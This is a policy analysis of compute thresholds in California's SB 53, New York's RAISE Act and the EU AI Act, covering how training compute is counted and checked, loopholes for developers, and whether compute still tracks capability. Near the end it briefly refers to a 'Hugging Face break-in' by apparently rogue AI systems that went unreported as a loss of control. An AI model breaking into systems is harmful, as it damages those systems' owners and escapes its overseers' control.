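SB 53 treats the retailer harshly, but complying shouldn't cost it much, because a weak model should need few safeguards. Exempting the laboratory is harder to defend. The laboratory can easily afford a safety framework, so the exemption doesn't serve the purpose of the revenue test. The exemption could also last for years. If the laboratory first earned $600 million in 2028, it would not become a large frontier developer until 2029. Legislators could fix this by applying the full duties to any frontier developer that exceeds either a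 revenue threshold or a spending threshold.

### Owners, investors and buyers

The laboratory's status could also depend on whether a funder controls it. If a technology company with revenue of $100 billion controls the laboratory, the two are affiliates and the laboratory counts as large. If the same company owns 30 per cent of the laboratory and supplies all its chips but does not control it, the company's revenue does not count. Neither state's definitions specify what amounts to control.

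A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none exceeds the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to deal with such arrangements, for example by using banking law's tests of common control. So few companies work at the frontier that an attempt would be obvious. This argument is persuasive for sham arrangements, but less so for genuine partnerships between independent companies. Their sample text would also be stronger with an affiliates clause like California's.

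Selling a model creates another gap. The original RAISE Act made a buyer responsible if it acquired all rights to a frontier model. The amended act and SB 53 define a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, so a company that only bought and operated a finished model would appear to have no duties as its developer.

### Small companies with strong models

None of the three tests covers the start-up, and lowering the thresholds enough to include it would also cover many harmless companies. Caputo (2025) explains why this problem could grow. Regulators could focus on large companies because pre-training took so many resources, but developers were beginning to find other ways to improve their models.

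Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to many developers, but argue that it would still be necessary because the most advanced companies would keep creating new risks that governments need to understand. If only a few companies behind the frontier could build models that help with biological weapons, a separate set of company rules might cover them. If many could, they say, governments might consider strict limits on who may possess such models, but these would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, which would help no matter who built the model used in an attack.

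## Can training compute be counted reliably?

The laws in California, New York and the EU all still rely on a count of training compute. Their defenders say that compute, unlike capability, is easy to measure. The arithmetic is mostly easy, but developers and regulators also have to agree on which operations to count, which is much harder.

### Two ways to estimate the total

A developer can estimate training compute from the chips it used or from the design of the model. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept either method. The hardware-based formula is:

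C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieve. Language models typically reach 20 to 60 per cent, because chips lose time moving data through memory and waiting for earlier calculations to finish. That range comes from *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre by Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025). Lennart Heim also co-wrote the 2024 defence of compute thresholds.

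The parameter-based formula is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes during training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working backwards to find how the parameter should change takes about four more.

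Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model released in 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU's threshold. The formula leaves out some of the computation that relates each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. Erben and colleagues' more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25, about 7 per cent more. The difference is small because only about 5 per cent of the training used very long texts.

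The hardware-based formula can be used to roughly check the total of 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Meta used 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations per second. The chips would have needed about 68 days to perform that many operations at 40 per cent utilisation, 45 days at 60 per cent and 136 days at 20 per cent. Leading training runs usually last two to four months, so the total is plausible. A full check would use the run's actual length and utilisation, which a developer can take from its own logs.

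Utilisation is the easiest part of the formula to get wrong. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies the Commission's formula to each stage of training. The total for the larger model, using utilisation measured on a smaller one, is 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.2 times the result of assuming 30 per cent utilisation throughout. One stage has a utilisation of 85 per cent, far above the usual range. The developers may have measured how busy the chips were instead of how much useful arithmetic they did, and the guidelines' phrase "GPU utilisation" does not clearly rule this out. The possible error made no legal difference here, because even at 100 per cent utilisation the chips would have performed only 7.1 × 10^23 operations.

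A developer could also miscount its training compute by a factor of two if it enters a chip's peak speed for the wrong precision. Chips typically run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the guidelines count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

### How much the estimates differ

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough information for both. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a factor of two would not be unusual. Developers that publish such details may also keep better records than those that don't.

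The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of the two numbers' product. If the estimates are 1.0 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, the geometric mean is about 1.18 × 10^25. But the study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, another kind of average, and elsewhere the study prefers the hardware-based method for regulation. The choice of average makes little difference, since the harmonic mean here is about 1.17 × 10^25. No average would correct an error that affects both estimates, such as leaving out a stage of training. Requiring two estimates is useful mainly because a large discrepancy gives the regulator a reason to ask questions.

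The Commission did not adopt this proposal. It asks for one estimate, which must be accurate to within 30 per cent in the developer's best judgement.

Errors of this size matter only near a threshold. Llama 3.1 405B would exceed 10^25 even if its true total were half the estimate. But suppose another model's total is 8 × 10^24 by the parameter-based method and 1.12 × 10^25 by the hardware-based one. The company's choice of method would then determine whether the EU presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. With a 30 per cent margin, the outcome is in doubt only for reported totals between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. If the compute of leading models grows fourfold a year, the 1.4-fold difference between the two methods equals about three months of growth.

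However, a company that wants to avoid the extra duties could plan to keep its total just below the threshold, so more models may end up in the doubtful range than would by chance. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* warns that technical ambiguities in how to count compute create loopholes, and a company just below the threshold has the most to gain from them.

Many more models are near the Commission's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, which helps to identify general-purpose models. The Commission based this figure on eight models with roughly a billion parameters each, whose training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest of the eight has 3.8 billion parameters but used the least compute, because its developer trained it on only 3.3 trillion tokens. A model with 600 million parameters used more because it processed 36 trillion tokens.

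The Commission's draft set the line at 10^22, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, a law firm's summary. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models in its original sample, which non-commercial groups had trained for research, were unrepresentative. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reports that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models at this level and another 126 that might have reached it, so outsiders were unsure about more than a third of the candidates. Developers know more about their own models, and a mistake at this line matters less because the duties are lighter.

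Developers can also estimate the total before training, as defenders of compute thresholds claim, but not far ahead. Erben and colleagues judge that estimates are very uncertain three to twelve months before the main run and become reliable in the two weeks before it, once the company has finished its trial runs and committed its chips. Breakdowns have little effect on the total. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this reduced utilisation by only about 1 per cent. Forecasting is harder when a company keeps training a model with no fixed end date, or later decides to add a long stage of reinforcement learning.

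### Which operations count?

Under Recital 111, part of the AI Act's preamble, training compute includes computation used for "activities and methods that are intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

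Erben and colleagues propose a narrower rule. A developer would count an operation if it directly updates the parameters of the final model, or if it creates training material that depends on the model's current state. The two approaches give the same result for some techniques and very different results for others.

| Use of compute | Erben and colleagues | European Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
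| Generating reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count, unless the data is publicly accessible |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | Leave out | Leave out |
| Discarded experiments | Leave out | Leave out |
| Merging separately trained models | Count any shared base once, then add the rest | Count the training of the combined parameters |
| Building a mixture-of-experts model from existing models | Count only the existing model with the most compute | Count the training of the combined parameters |
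| Attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning | Count | Count, under the general rule |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The study would leave out the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the data, just as nobody counts the effort of people who write ordinary text. It also argues for treating companies that generate their own data and companies that buy it the same way. But it acknowledges that the recital expressly lists synthetic data generation. The guidelines follow the recital for data that is not publicly accessible, and they include rejected samples, so a company that generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

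Including the compute used to generate training data can change the total considerably. A model uses about two operations per parameter to generate a token and about six to train on one. Suppose the generating model is the same size as the new one and the company keeps one token in ten. Each token kept then requires 20 operations per parameter for generation, because ten tokens were generated to get it, and six for training. The total would be 26 under the guidelines and six under the study's method.

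A company could reduce its count under the study's rule by using less compute for training and more for generating better data. It could also do so under the Commission's rule by publishing the data, although this would not make the model any less capable. The Commission's rule is also hard to follow when the data comes from another company's private model, whose size and hardware are secret. UltraFeedback, a well-known dataset, used answers from 17 models, many of them private. The Commission's approach fits the recital much better, but the study's would be easier to apply.

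Distillation raises a similar problem because both approaches ignore the compute used to train the teacher model. If a teacher took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train and its student took 5 × 10^24, the student would fall below the EU threshold even if it had learned most of its skills from the teacher, whose training compute was 50 times the threshold. A practical reason for leaving out the teacher's compute is that one teacher can have many students, and nobody knows how much to assign to each.

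However, the study would count the compute used to run the teacher when the student learns from the teacher's detailed outputs, such as its probability for each possible next word. This doesn't clearly follow from the study's rule, because a developer could store those outputs and use them to train other students. The study lists distillation among the problems that still need work.

Neither approach counts the compute used for discarded experiments, because they help the final model only through what researchers learn from them. The Commission also excludes failed experiments in generating synthetic data, but it includes the compute used to generate rejected samples in successful ones. If a company generates 100 answers and keeps ten, it counts the compute for all 100. If it generates the other 90 in a separate trial and then abandons that trial, it could argue that the trial was a failed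 experiment. A regulator would need detailed records to tell these cases apart.

Developers can merge models by combining their parameters. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, makes two copies, trains each copy with another 10^24 FLOP and then averages their parameters. The study would count the base once, for a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines do not address shared bases, but counting the same operations twice would make little sense.

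A mixture-of-experts model is divided into many groups of parameters, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so the parameter-based formula must include only the active parameters. For example, a model with one trillion parameters might use 50 billion for each token. If its developer trains it on 20 trillion tokens, the correct total is 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both the European and Californian thresholds.

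The two approaches disagree when a company builds such a model from existing ones. If it combines ten models that each took 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the study's rule gives a total of 5 × 10^24 and the Commission's gives 5 × 10^25. The study adopts its rule because it is practical and because combining models may not create new abilities. The study acknowledges that a company could use this rule to hide compute, which is a good reason to prefer the Commission's version. A company could still keep the ten models separate and send each question to the most suitable one. The study's rule would not add up their compute, because the company has not changed any model's parameters.

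### Reinforcement learning and safety work

In reinforcement learning, a model's attempts at a task can take far more compute than adjusting the model afterwards. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of 540 to one. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves depended on the program's current state.

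A developer that applied the parameter-based formula only to the learning step would miss almost all of this compute. The hardware-based formula counts everything that runs on the developer's chips, which can be too much. For example, the guidelines let developers leave out the training of a separate model that scores the attempts, but those operations may be hard to separate from the rest if they ran on the same chips. The gap between the two estimates could therefore grow as developers use more reinforcement learning. The study reports that DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of R1's compute after pre-training, whereas one common kind of fine-tuning used about 1 per cent of Llama 3.1 405B's.

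The study would let developers skip detailed tracking of smaller operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, to reduce paperwork. This would be harmless for most models, but a developer that left these operations out of a total of 1.2 × 10^25 could report about 9.6 × 10^24 and stay below the EU threshold.

Counting rules can also affect safety. If a company had to count the compute it used to test for dangers, it might test less near a threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* therefore says that counting rules should not discourage companies from reducing risks. The Commission leaves evaluations and red-teaming out of its compute count. The paper advises against a similar exemption for safety training, because such training can also make a model more capable. This seems right, since a company could use the exemption to describe much of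 its ordinary fine-tuning as safety work.

California's rules are much less detailed. SB 53 includes later training in the total, but it does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or merging, or prescribe a method or a margin of error. A developer that uses 9 × 10^25 operations for training and 2 × 10^25 to generate private data could reasonably conclude that it is below California's threshold of 10^26. Under the Commission's rules, its total would be 1.1 × 10^26.

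### When another company modifies the model

In the EU, a company that keeps training its own model adds the new compute to the old total. A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new model if the change is significant enough. The European Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original model was in the systemic-risk category, the new one is too, and its provider must notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

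The Commission chose a fraction instead of a fixed number so that the test would apply equally to large and small models. Training a larger model on the same text takes proportionally more compute. When both totals are calculated with the parameter-based formula, the number of parameters cancels out, so the test is whether the company trained the model on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 5.2 trillion tokens, or 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

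The European Commission admits that few modifications are that large, and says in its FAQ that the high threshold is meant to spare most companies that adapt existing models. But a company could teach a model a dangerous specialty with far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission says that original providers cannot reasonably foresee the effects of the larger modifications, which suggests that they should foresee the risks of the smaller ones.

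A company that modifies a model may not know how much compute the original took to train. If it cannot estimate the figure, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Suppose a company uses 10^25 FLOP to modify a model that took 6 × 10^25 to train. If the original developer has published that total, the limit is 2 × 10^25 and the modification is below it. If the total is unpublished and the company cannot estimate it, the limit falls to about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification makes the company a provider with systemic-risk duties.

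SB 53 has no such fraction, and its threshold applies only to the compute that each developer uses or plans to use itself. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. The total is above 10^26, but neither company has used that much itself, so both appear to fall outside SB 53. In the EU, both would have the stricter duties, because the first company is above the threshold of 10^25 and the second added more than a third of the original compute.

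The European rules appear to have a smaller gap of the same kind. If the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a second company adds 2 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25. The original provider stayed below the threshold. The second company would not normally count as a provider, because it used less than a third of the original compute. Neither would have to notify the Commission unless the change was significant for some other reason.

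### Checking a developer's figures

Regulators mostly rely on figures that developers supply. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies this as a common feature of compute rules in the jurisdictions it covers. SB 53 does not require a developer to report its compute total to the state, so a company that believes it is below 10^26 operations does not have to show anyone its calculations.

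The easiest check is to compare a developer's two estimates, and perhaps a third based on the electricity used in training. Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence that the developer had broken the rules. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so a difference between twofold and tenfold would be hard to interpret. A dishonest developer could also invent figures that agree.

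Cloud companies could provide more independent evidence, because they already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long so they can bill for them. Heim and Koessler had this kind of outside check in mind. But *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) distinguishes between measuring how much computing a customer did and finding out what it was for. The same chips could run one large training job, several small ones or a service for users. The chip time used to train Llama 3.1 405B could instead have trained four models at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP each, all below the European threshold.

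Billing records show the most compute a customer could have used for one model. Data about traffic between chips could help show whether the chips were working on a single training run. A developer could still split its work among several cloud companies, and many of the largest developers own their data centres or belong to the same company as their cloud provider.

Regulators could look for undeclared training runs by tracking the hardware. The study suggests keeping a map of large clusters based on public announcements, chip sales, satellite images and energy use. The map would show who could train a powerful model, but not who had. In 2024, for example, Meta announced plans involving 350,000 H100 chips. If it ran them all together at 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^25 operations in about 20 hours.

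Regulators could also look for models that perform unusually well for their reported compute. The developer of such a model might have under-reported the total, but it might instead have used a more efficient training method, so the discrepancy is at best a reason to investigate.

Employees are better placed to explain what the chips were doing. They might know that a company left a stage of reinforcement learning out of its compute total or relabelled a successful data-generation project as a failed experiment. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations. Gao (2026), writing for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the AI Office has also opened a confidential reporting channel for people who work with AI providers. The channel only helps if someone knows about a violation and is willing to report it.

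The AI Office can evaluate a finished model and might learn its size, but it cannot learn from the model how many tokens the developer used or how many samples the developer rejected. Officials would still need the training records and enough staff to examine them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began.

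The AI Office's powers over cloud companies are much less certain. Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act lets regulators obtain customers' records from cloud companies or require them to identify customers who rent large amounts of compute. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, so new European powers would also need cooperation from other governments, especially the United States. The 2023 executive order's provisions on large clusters and foreign cloud customers would have helped, but they are no longer in force. Erben and colleagues suggest that, without new powers, developers could ask their cloud companies to confirm their totals. Honest developers might do this, but a company that had under-reported its compute would have no reason to.

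## Does training compute still track capability?

Even an accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if it indicates what the model can do. The language models trained with the most compute have usually been among the most capable of their time. But a fixed legal threshold works only if the models above it remain more capable than the ones below it for as long as it is in force. The number of exceptions has grown since 2024, and they include some of the best models in the world.

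### Why an average is easier to predict than a skill

A scaling law relates a model's prediction error, which researchers call its loss, to its training compute. A simple version is:

L = E + k / C^a

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the error that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers find k and a by training many models and fitting a curve to the results. The exponent a is about 0.15 for the language models that DeepMind researchers studied in 2022. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 30 per cent of the avoidable error, and a hundred times the compute removes about half. The curve assumes that developers keep using the same methods. A better method lowers k, so the same compute produces a lower loss.

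Loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so strengths and weaknesses in particular subjects mostly cancel out, which doesn't happen in a single test. A larger model can also give the right answer a higher probability than a small model does and still get the question wrong. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is A. The small model gives A a probability of 0.30 and B 0.28, so it answers correctly. The larger model gives A 0.36 and B 0.40, so it answers B.

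*Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used small models to forecast how two larger ones, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, would score on eight standard tests. On four tests the forecasts were within 2 percentage points. On the other four they missed by an average of 6.9 points, and scores on those tests also fluctuated between versions of the same model saved close together in training. Dangerous skills are probably even harder to forecast, because small models score near zero on them, so researchers have nothing to extrapolate from.

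Combining many tests restores some of the regularity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Its method predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and uses no information about compute. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale, and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65. The best models have gained about 0.55 units a year.

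A single overall score still hides differences that matter to a regulator. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall scores predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Two models with the same overall score could therefore differ in the skill that led lawmakers to act, such as finding software flaws.

### How far a fixed threshold drifts in two years

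Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI's 2024 paper *Algorithmic progress in language models*, is that the compute needed for a given level halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. The estimate is based on 231 models.

Newer figures are mostly similar. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review from February 2026, estimates that pre-training efficiency improves several-fold per year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from the same month, compares Epoch's older figure with a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (2025). These three figures agree less than they seem to, because *The Price of Progress* infers efficiency from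 the cost of running models, while Epoch's figure is based on the compute used to train them.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute that favours strict limits on AI, gives a far higher estimate. It estimates that the smallest amount of training compute that reaches a given level of capability falls about sixtyfold a year, or halves every two months. That figure depends on subjective weights for the different levels and leaves out proprietary models with unknown compute. A reply on the forum LessWrong, under the post of the same name, notes that several levels unaffected by the most suspect models still show a 16- to 26-fold fall. Catch-up progress is the right measure for under-inclusion because it includes everything that followers learn from leaders. The table shows how each rate would affect a threshold of 10^26.

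| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Compute needed after two years to match a 10^26 model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, slowest rate in its interval | 1.8 times | 3 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 2.8 times | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 6 × 10^24 |
| MIRI, catch-up | 60 times | 3 × 10^22 |

At the fastest rate, someone could match the original model for about $20,000 of computing at Heim and Koessler's prices. Such a rate is unlikely to last two years for models of this size. But even at the central estimate, a developer could match the original model with an eighth of the compute, and SB 53 would not cover the new model.

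The drift is also large when measured in capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that, among models trained with the same compute, capability has risen by about 0.4 units a year on their scale. Over two years that is 0.8 units, about three-quarters of the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5. They also convert the scale into the length of task a model can complete at a set success rate, where length is the time the task takes a person. By their formula, a gain of 0.8 units makes the tasks about 19 times longer, which would take a model with GPT-4's score from about 4 minutes to about 70. If the best models gain 0.55 units a year and 0.4 of that comes without extra compute, a regulator who watched only compute would have missed most of the recent progress.

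*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that many algorithmic improvements help large models far more than small ones, so developers who train small models benefit less. An earlier study had put the total gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for models trained with only 10^16 FLOP the gain could be as low as twentyfold. Most of the measured progress came from the move to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 times at 10^25.

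This is awkward for the existing laws, because their thresholds are at the large end, where the gains are greatest. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments have to lower a threshold if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models with less compute. It adds that controls on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip were ever enough to train such a model.

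### What the pre-training curve leaves out

Scaling laws and most efficiency estimates describe pre-training, but reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 get much of their ability from later reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, science or programming.

OpenAI and Anthropic published unusually direct evidence about this at the end of 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the pre-training loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers use such figures to agree on limits. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing his own company's curve and warning that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning at all. The table gives some of the OpenAI figures from his article, as reported in oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026). The last column is a capability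 index.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have indistinguishable losses, but their capability scores differ by 15.5 points. GPT-4.5 clearly has the lowest loss but is weaker than o1 and o3. Anthropic's models follow the same pattern. oaoage reports nearly equal losses for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet but index scores of 130, 133 and 140.

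SB 53 and the AI Act both count the operations used in reinforcement learning. Counting them helps only if capability rises with total compute, and GPT-5 suggests that it need not. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks, including one of PhD-level science questions. On the scale that Ho and colleagues built, GPT-5 is 0.56 units ahead, or about a year of progress at the frontier. A compute threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

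Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute is now outdated for the same reason. According to oaoage's summary, Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. A legal threshold that ignored training after pre-training would create the same incentive.

Larger pre-training runs still produce better predictors, however. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) cited growing evidence that pre-training might be reaching a limit, but the loss curves that Anthropic and OpenAI have now published kept falling. Developers have also found other ways to make a model more capable.

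Letting a model compute for longer before it answers can improve its performance without any more training, and this is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen five- to tenfold a year for the leading models. If this continued for two years, a task that costs $1,000 to run today would cost between $10 and $40. More users could then afford to run a model that falls below a training-compute threshold for long enough to perform well above its usual level.

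Specialised models weaken the link between compute and capability in a different way. A scaling law describes one kind of data, so the loss of a model trained on DNA cannot be compared with the loss of one trained on English. Their compute totals cannot be compared either, because a specialised developer uses every operation on a single field. For such models, 10^26 operations does not correspond to any particular level of skill.

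### DeepSeek-V3 and R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its general model V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, R1, in January 2025. It published enough detail to estimate V3's training compute. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The parameter-based formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

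The hardware figures support this. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours of pre-training on Nvidia's H800, whose peak speed is about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At that speed throughout, the chips would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations, so the estimate implies a utilisation of 35 per cent, which is normal. V3 did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, though, and relative to the chip's faster 8-bit peak, utilisation is about 17 per cent. If about a fifth of R1's compute came after pre-training, as Erben and colleagues report, R1's total was about 4.1 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold and about a twenty-fifth of California's.

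Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months before V3, took more than eleven times as much compute. DeepSeek's technical report compares the two:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10^24 FLOP) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 88.5 | 88.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, PhD-level science | 59.1 | 51.1 |
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 90.2 | 73.8 |

R1 was close to o1, then OpenAI's best released model. It scored 79.8 per cent on a mathematics competition for American school pupils, against 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 on GPQA Diamond, against 75.7. OpenAI has never published o1's compute, but outside estimates put GPT-4o, whose pre-training loss was nearly the same as o1's, well above 10^25 operations. The scores show that a model below the EU threshold could match the kind of capability the AI Act uses to define its stricter category, though they come from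 general academic tests and do not establish that R1 was equally good at anything dangerous.

DeepSeek's results also include a direct test of distillation. Its researchers took a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba and trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on worked answers that R1 had helped to produce. On the same mathematics competition, the copy trained with reinforcement learning scored 47 per cent and the copy trained on the worked answers scored 72.6 per cent. Training on a stronger model's answers can evidently improve a model more than a long run of reinforcement learning, even though the compute used to train the stronger model doesn't count towards the weaker model's legal total. Soon after R1's release, OpenAI said it had signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models.

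Both DeepSeek models were trained with well over 10^23 FLOP, the threshold that helps to identify a general-purpose model under EU law, so the ordinary duties apply, minus the exemptions for open-source models. The presumption of high-impact capabilities does not apply, so the Commission would have to designate the models. Its case would have been much stronger in January 2025, when R1 arguably matched the most advanced models, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models did not take effect until August. By then OpenAI was about to release GPT-5, which is 0.37 units ahead of o1 on the scale that Ho and colleagues use. If R1 was about as capable as o1, it was roughly eight months behind the frontier when the rules took effect.

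The Commission could still argue for designating R1 because of its reach, since DeepSeek's app was one of the most downloaded in the world in early 2025. But designation would bind only DeepSeek, not the people who had already downloaded R1. California's SB 53 was not yet law when R1 came out, and it would have imposed no duties on a developer that had never used more than 10^26 operations on a model.

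### Anthropic's models below 10^26

Anthropic is harder for defenders of compute thresholds to treat as a special case than DeepSeek, which was a follower. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders overestimate how much compute the company uses, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that some took considerably less. He attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, and he expected progress to speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much.

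Anthropic has not published each model's total training compute or its method of counting. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, which SB 53 also counts. It is unclear whether he included the compute used to generate private training data, which would matter mainly in the EU.

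Readers disagreed about what the statement implies. backslashN took it as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large clusters of chips. Vladimir Nesov, who regularly publishes estimates of training compute, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He noted that McCandlish had said "most", so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above 10^26. He guessed that several versions of Opus, the next size down, are below it.

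Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models, so if he is right now, that guess was at least three times too high. *My picture of the present in AI* puts Mythos at about 10^27, based on what the company's chips could have done in three months. That estimate may be right, but it uses much the same reasoning that led outsiders to overestimate the smaller models. Heim and Koessler had rated compute highly for how easily outsiders can check it, but even attentive outsiders did not know whether some of the world's most widely used models were above a legal threshold until the company told them.

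Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, according to a note by Mollick quoted in Willison (2025). The company expected future models to be much bigger. Twenty-one months later, most of its new models were still below 10^26 FLOP, although they were far more capable.

Under SB 53, a Claude model below the compute threshold is not a frontier model, so the law's model-specific duties do not apply to it. Anthropic publishes safety reports on such models voluntarily.

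Anthropic is almost certainly still a large frontier developer. Its revenue is far above $500 million, and a single model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to meet the compute test. If Mythos or Fable passed that threshold, Anthropic still has to publish a safety framework, but the framework has to cover only its few largest models and not most of its releases.

McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 compute threshold alone had left the Hugging Face break-in unregulated. The state gave a less specific explanation, saying that the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). SB 53 requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured, so a lower compute threshold might not have made the break-in reportable.

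The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 works better here. McCandlish, whose company now recommends the same threshold for large developers in the United States, said it would probably bring more Claude models under regulation. This implies that some Claude models are between 10^25 and 10^26, and the AI Act already presumes that those models have high-impact capabilities. However, a model that took "considerably less" than 10^26 could be below both thresholds.

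### Can compute still pick out the leading developers?

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this and still argue that a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as it leads regulators to the few companies where new dangers are likely to appear first. Those companies still need enormous clusters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. A company that finds a more efficient method can also use it at full scale to build a better model. McCandlish himself says that compute remains an important foundation of AI research.

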